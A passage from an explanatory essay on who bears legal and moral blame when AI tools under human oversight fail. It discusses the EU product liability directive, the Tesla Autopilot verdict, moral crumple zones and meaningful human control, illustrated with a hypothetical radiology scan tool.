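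The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, instructions that omit a limitation required by Article 13 could arguably trigger this presumption, though the manufacturer can rebut it. The directive does not presume that a product with complete instructions is safe.

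Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under the European Union's recitals, this means the most advanced knowledge accessible, whatever the particular manufacturer knew. A company therefore can't use this defence merely because it never tested its tool on blurred scans.

Under Article 13 of the directive, if a defective tool and a careless radiologist together injure a patient, the radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If this rule about other people's mistakes had applied to the Tesla verdict, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation, even though McGee was mostly to blame.

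This protects the patient more than the radiologist. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the compensation from the radiologist or, more realistically, from her hospital. If the overseer is the one injured, their own fault can reduce or eliminate their claim, so a manufacturer could still argue that an injured driver ignored a warning.

| | Florida law in the Tesla case | EU directive |
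|---|---|---|
| Can a warning excuse an unsafe design? | The manual's warnings did not defeat the design claim | No, according to recital 31 |
| What if the user never read the warning? | The warning claim normally fails, unless the maker is to blame for that | No specific rule, but foreseeable use can include inattention |
| Does the overseer's fault reduce what the maker owes an injured bystander? | Yes, Tesla's share of the compensation was 33 per cent | No |
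| Who proves that the product is defective? | The claimant, with expert testimony for a design defect | The claimant, with help from several presumptions |

A manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to injured people. A licence term that makes the radiologist responsible for checking every result therefore does not stop a patient from suing the manufacturer. The term may still matter in a dispute between the manufacturer and the hospital.

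The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but discrimination or purely financial loss is not enough for a claim. A person who loses a benefit because a case officer trusted a faulty recommendation would usually have to rely on other law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules.

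### Operators who absorb the blame

Compensation is only one part of blame. An overseer can lose her job, licence or reputation even if somebody else pays the victim.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators often take the blame for automated systems they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator closest to an accident similarly absorbs responsibility, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

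One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the indicator in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed the valve was shut, and could fairly say afterwards that their instruments had misled them. If page 200 of a manual had stated that the indicator did not show the valve's actual position, that defence would have been weaker, even though the control room would have looked the same during the accident.

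Elish examines a few well-known accidents, so she can explain how an operator can end up with the blame but not how often this happens. The Tesla case only partly fits her account. The jury assigned most of the responsibility to the driver, but he had more control than she assumes operators have, since he could have looked up, and Tesla was also held liable.

Ben Green's criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) starts earlier, with an agency's decision to use a tool. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He argued that the promise of oversight still makes flawed tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift accountability to front-line staff.

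A list of limitations can have the same effect. A benefits agency might buy a tool that it knows is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and justify the purchase by saying it has told its case officers about the problem. Green would require the agency to show, before using the tool, that the tool is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's justification.

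The experiments on informed users support Green's doubts about what overseers can do. His claim that accountability shifts to them rests more on argument than on data about who was blamed. His remedy also requires disclosure, because an agency can't justify using a tool, and the public can't question that justification, without knowing how often and where the tool fails.

### Understanding and responsibility in the same person

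The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

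Disclosure can leave one party understanding a system's limitations and another accepting responsibility for it. McGee accepted that he was responsible for the car, but he thought it would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla's manual shows that the company knew it might not, yet Tesla argued that the crash was McGee's fault alone. The same could happen in a hospital if the radiologist signs a form accepting responsibility for every result, and the engineers who know the tool's weaknesses believe the form ends their own responsibility.

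Someone other than the overseer can meet the condition. A hospital manager may know that the tool misses bleeds on blurred scans and that the night shift has no time to re-read them, and accept responsibility for using it anyway. A missed bleed could then reasonably be blamed on the manager's decision. But an organisation could meet the condition too easily by naming one person who knows the tool's limitations and has no power to change anything. Anyone applying the condition therefore also needs to ask what that person could have done.

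### Why silence would not protect overseers

None of these criticisms is a good reason to tell overseers less. If the maker doesn't mention blur, the radiologist won't know which scans to re-read and the hospital won't know to send blurred scans to a second reader. Ignorance also doesn't reliably protect an overseer from blame. The jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible even though he had read none of the manual's warnings.

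Manuals and records can also be used against the maker. Tesla's manual limited the steering function to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed McGee to use it on a two-lane county road, and the plaintiffs relied on that mismatch to argue that the design was defective. They also had records showing that, in the three months McGee owned the car, it had shut off Autopilot 23 times because he was not paying attention (events called "strikeouts"). He could often restart Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use.

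A partial list of limits can be especially damaging to the maker. Suppose the scan tool's manual mentions blur but not a weakness with one brand of scanner, and a claimant obtains test results showing that the maker knew about both. The maker can hardly argue that it thought users didn't need such information. The claimant can use this evidence only if the maker ran the tests and the claimant can get the results, which is why the EU directive's rules on evidence matter.

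Deployers can also be to blame, as well as the maker. They decide how many staff work a shift and how many cases each handles, and the AI Act will require them to follow the instructions for a high-risk system. If the manual tells radiologists to re-read blurred scans and the hospital leaves them no time to do it, the manual becomes evidence against the hospital. Employers also commonly have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so the radiologist may never pay damages herself. A hospital that develops a tool for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the new directive.

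### From "she was informed" to "she could have known in time"

Anyone who uses a disclosure record to blame an overseer assumes that, because she was informed, she could have known in time that the system was failing. That assumption can be wrong at any of the five steps.

The weakness may have appeared only with last month's update, the manual may never have left the purchasing office, or its wording may have been too technical for the overseer. A training certificate doesn't show that she understood the course, and even a sincere acknowledgement can be misleading. McGee, for example, understood that he was in charge of the car but was wrong about what it would do.

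The assumption fails most seriously at the last step, because the record of the first four can be complete even if the radiologist could not use the information when she had to decide. In the earlier example, the tool clears 1,000 scans and misses ten problems, four of them on blurred scans. The radiologist has five hours to re-read scans, enough for 100 at three minutes each. If the manual also told her to verify every result, she would need 50 hours.

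The instruction to check every scan formally covers all ten misses. After a patient is harmed, a court looks at one scan, where three minutes would have been enough to find the bleed. The same is true of the other nine, but beforehand she had to choose among 1,000 scans. The warning about blur would have led her to at most four of the misses, and the instruction to check everything gave her no reason to pick the other six.

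It is fair to blame an informed overseer when the manual names a specific condition and she knows about it, can see that it applies, and has the time and authority to act. For example, if a radiologist has an hour set aside for re-reading blurred scans but signs off a visibly blurred one without opening it, the record of her sign-off is fair evidence against her.

To tell these cases apart, a court or employer needs to know what was on the screen, how many scans she had to read that day and whether she was free to overrule the tool. The maker and the hospital hold most of that evidence. It would be fairer if whichever of them relies on the disclosure record also had to prove those facts, instead of the overseer having to disprove them.
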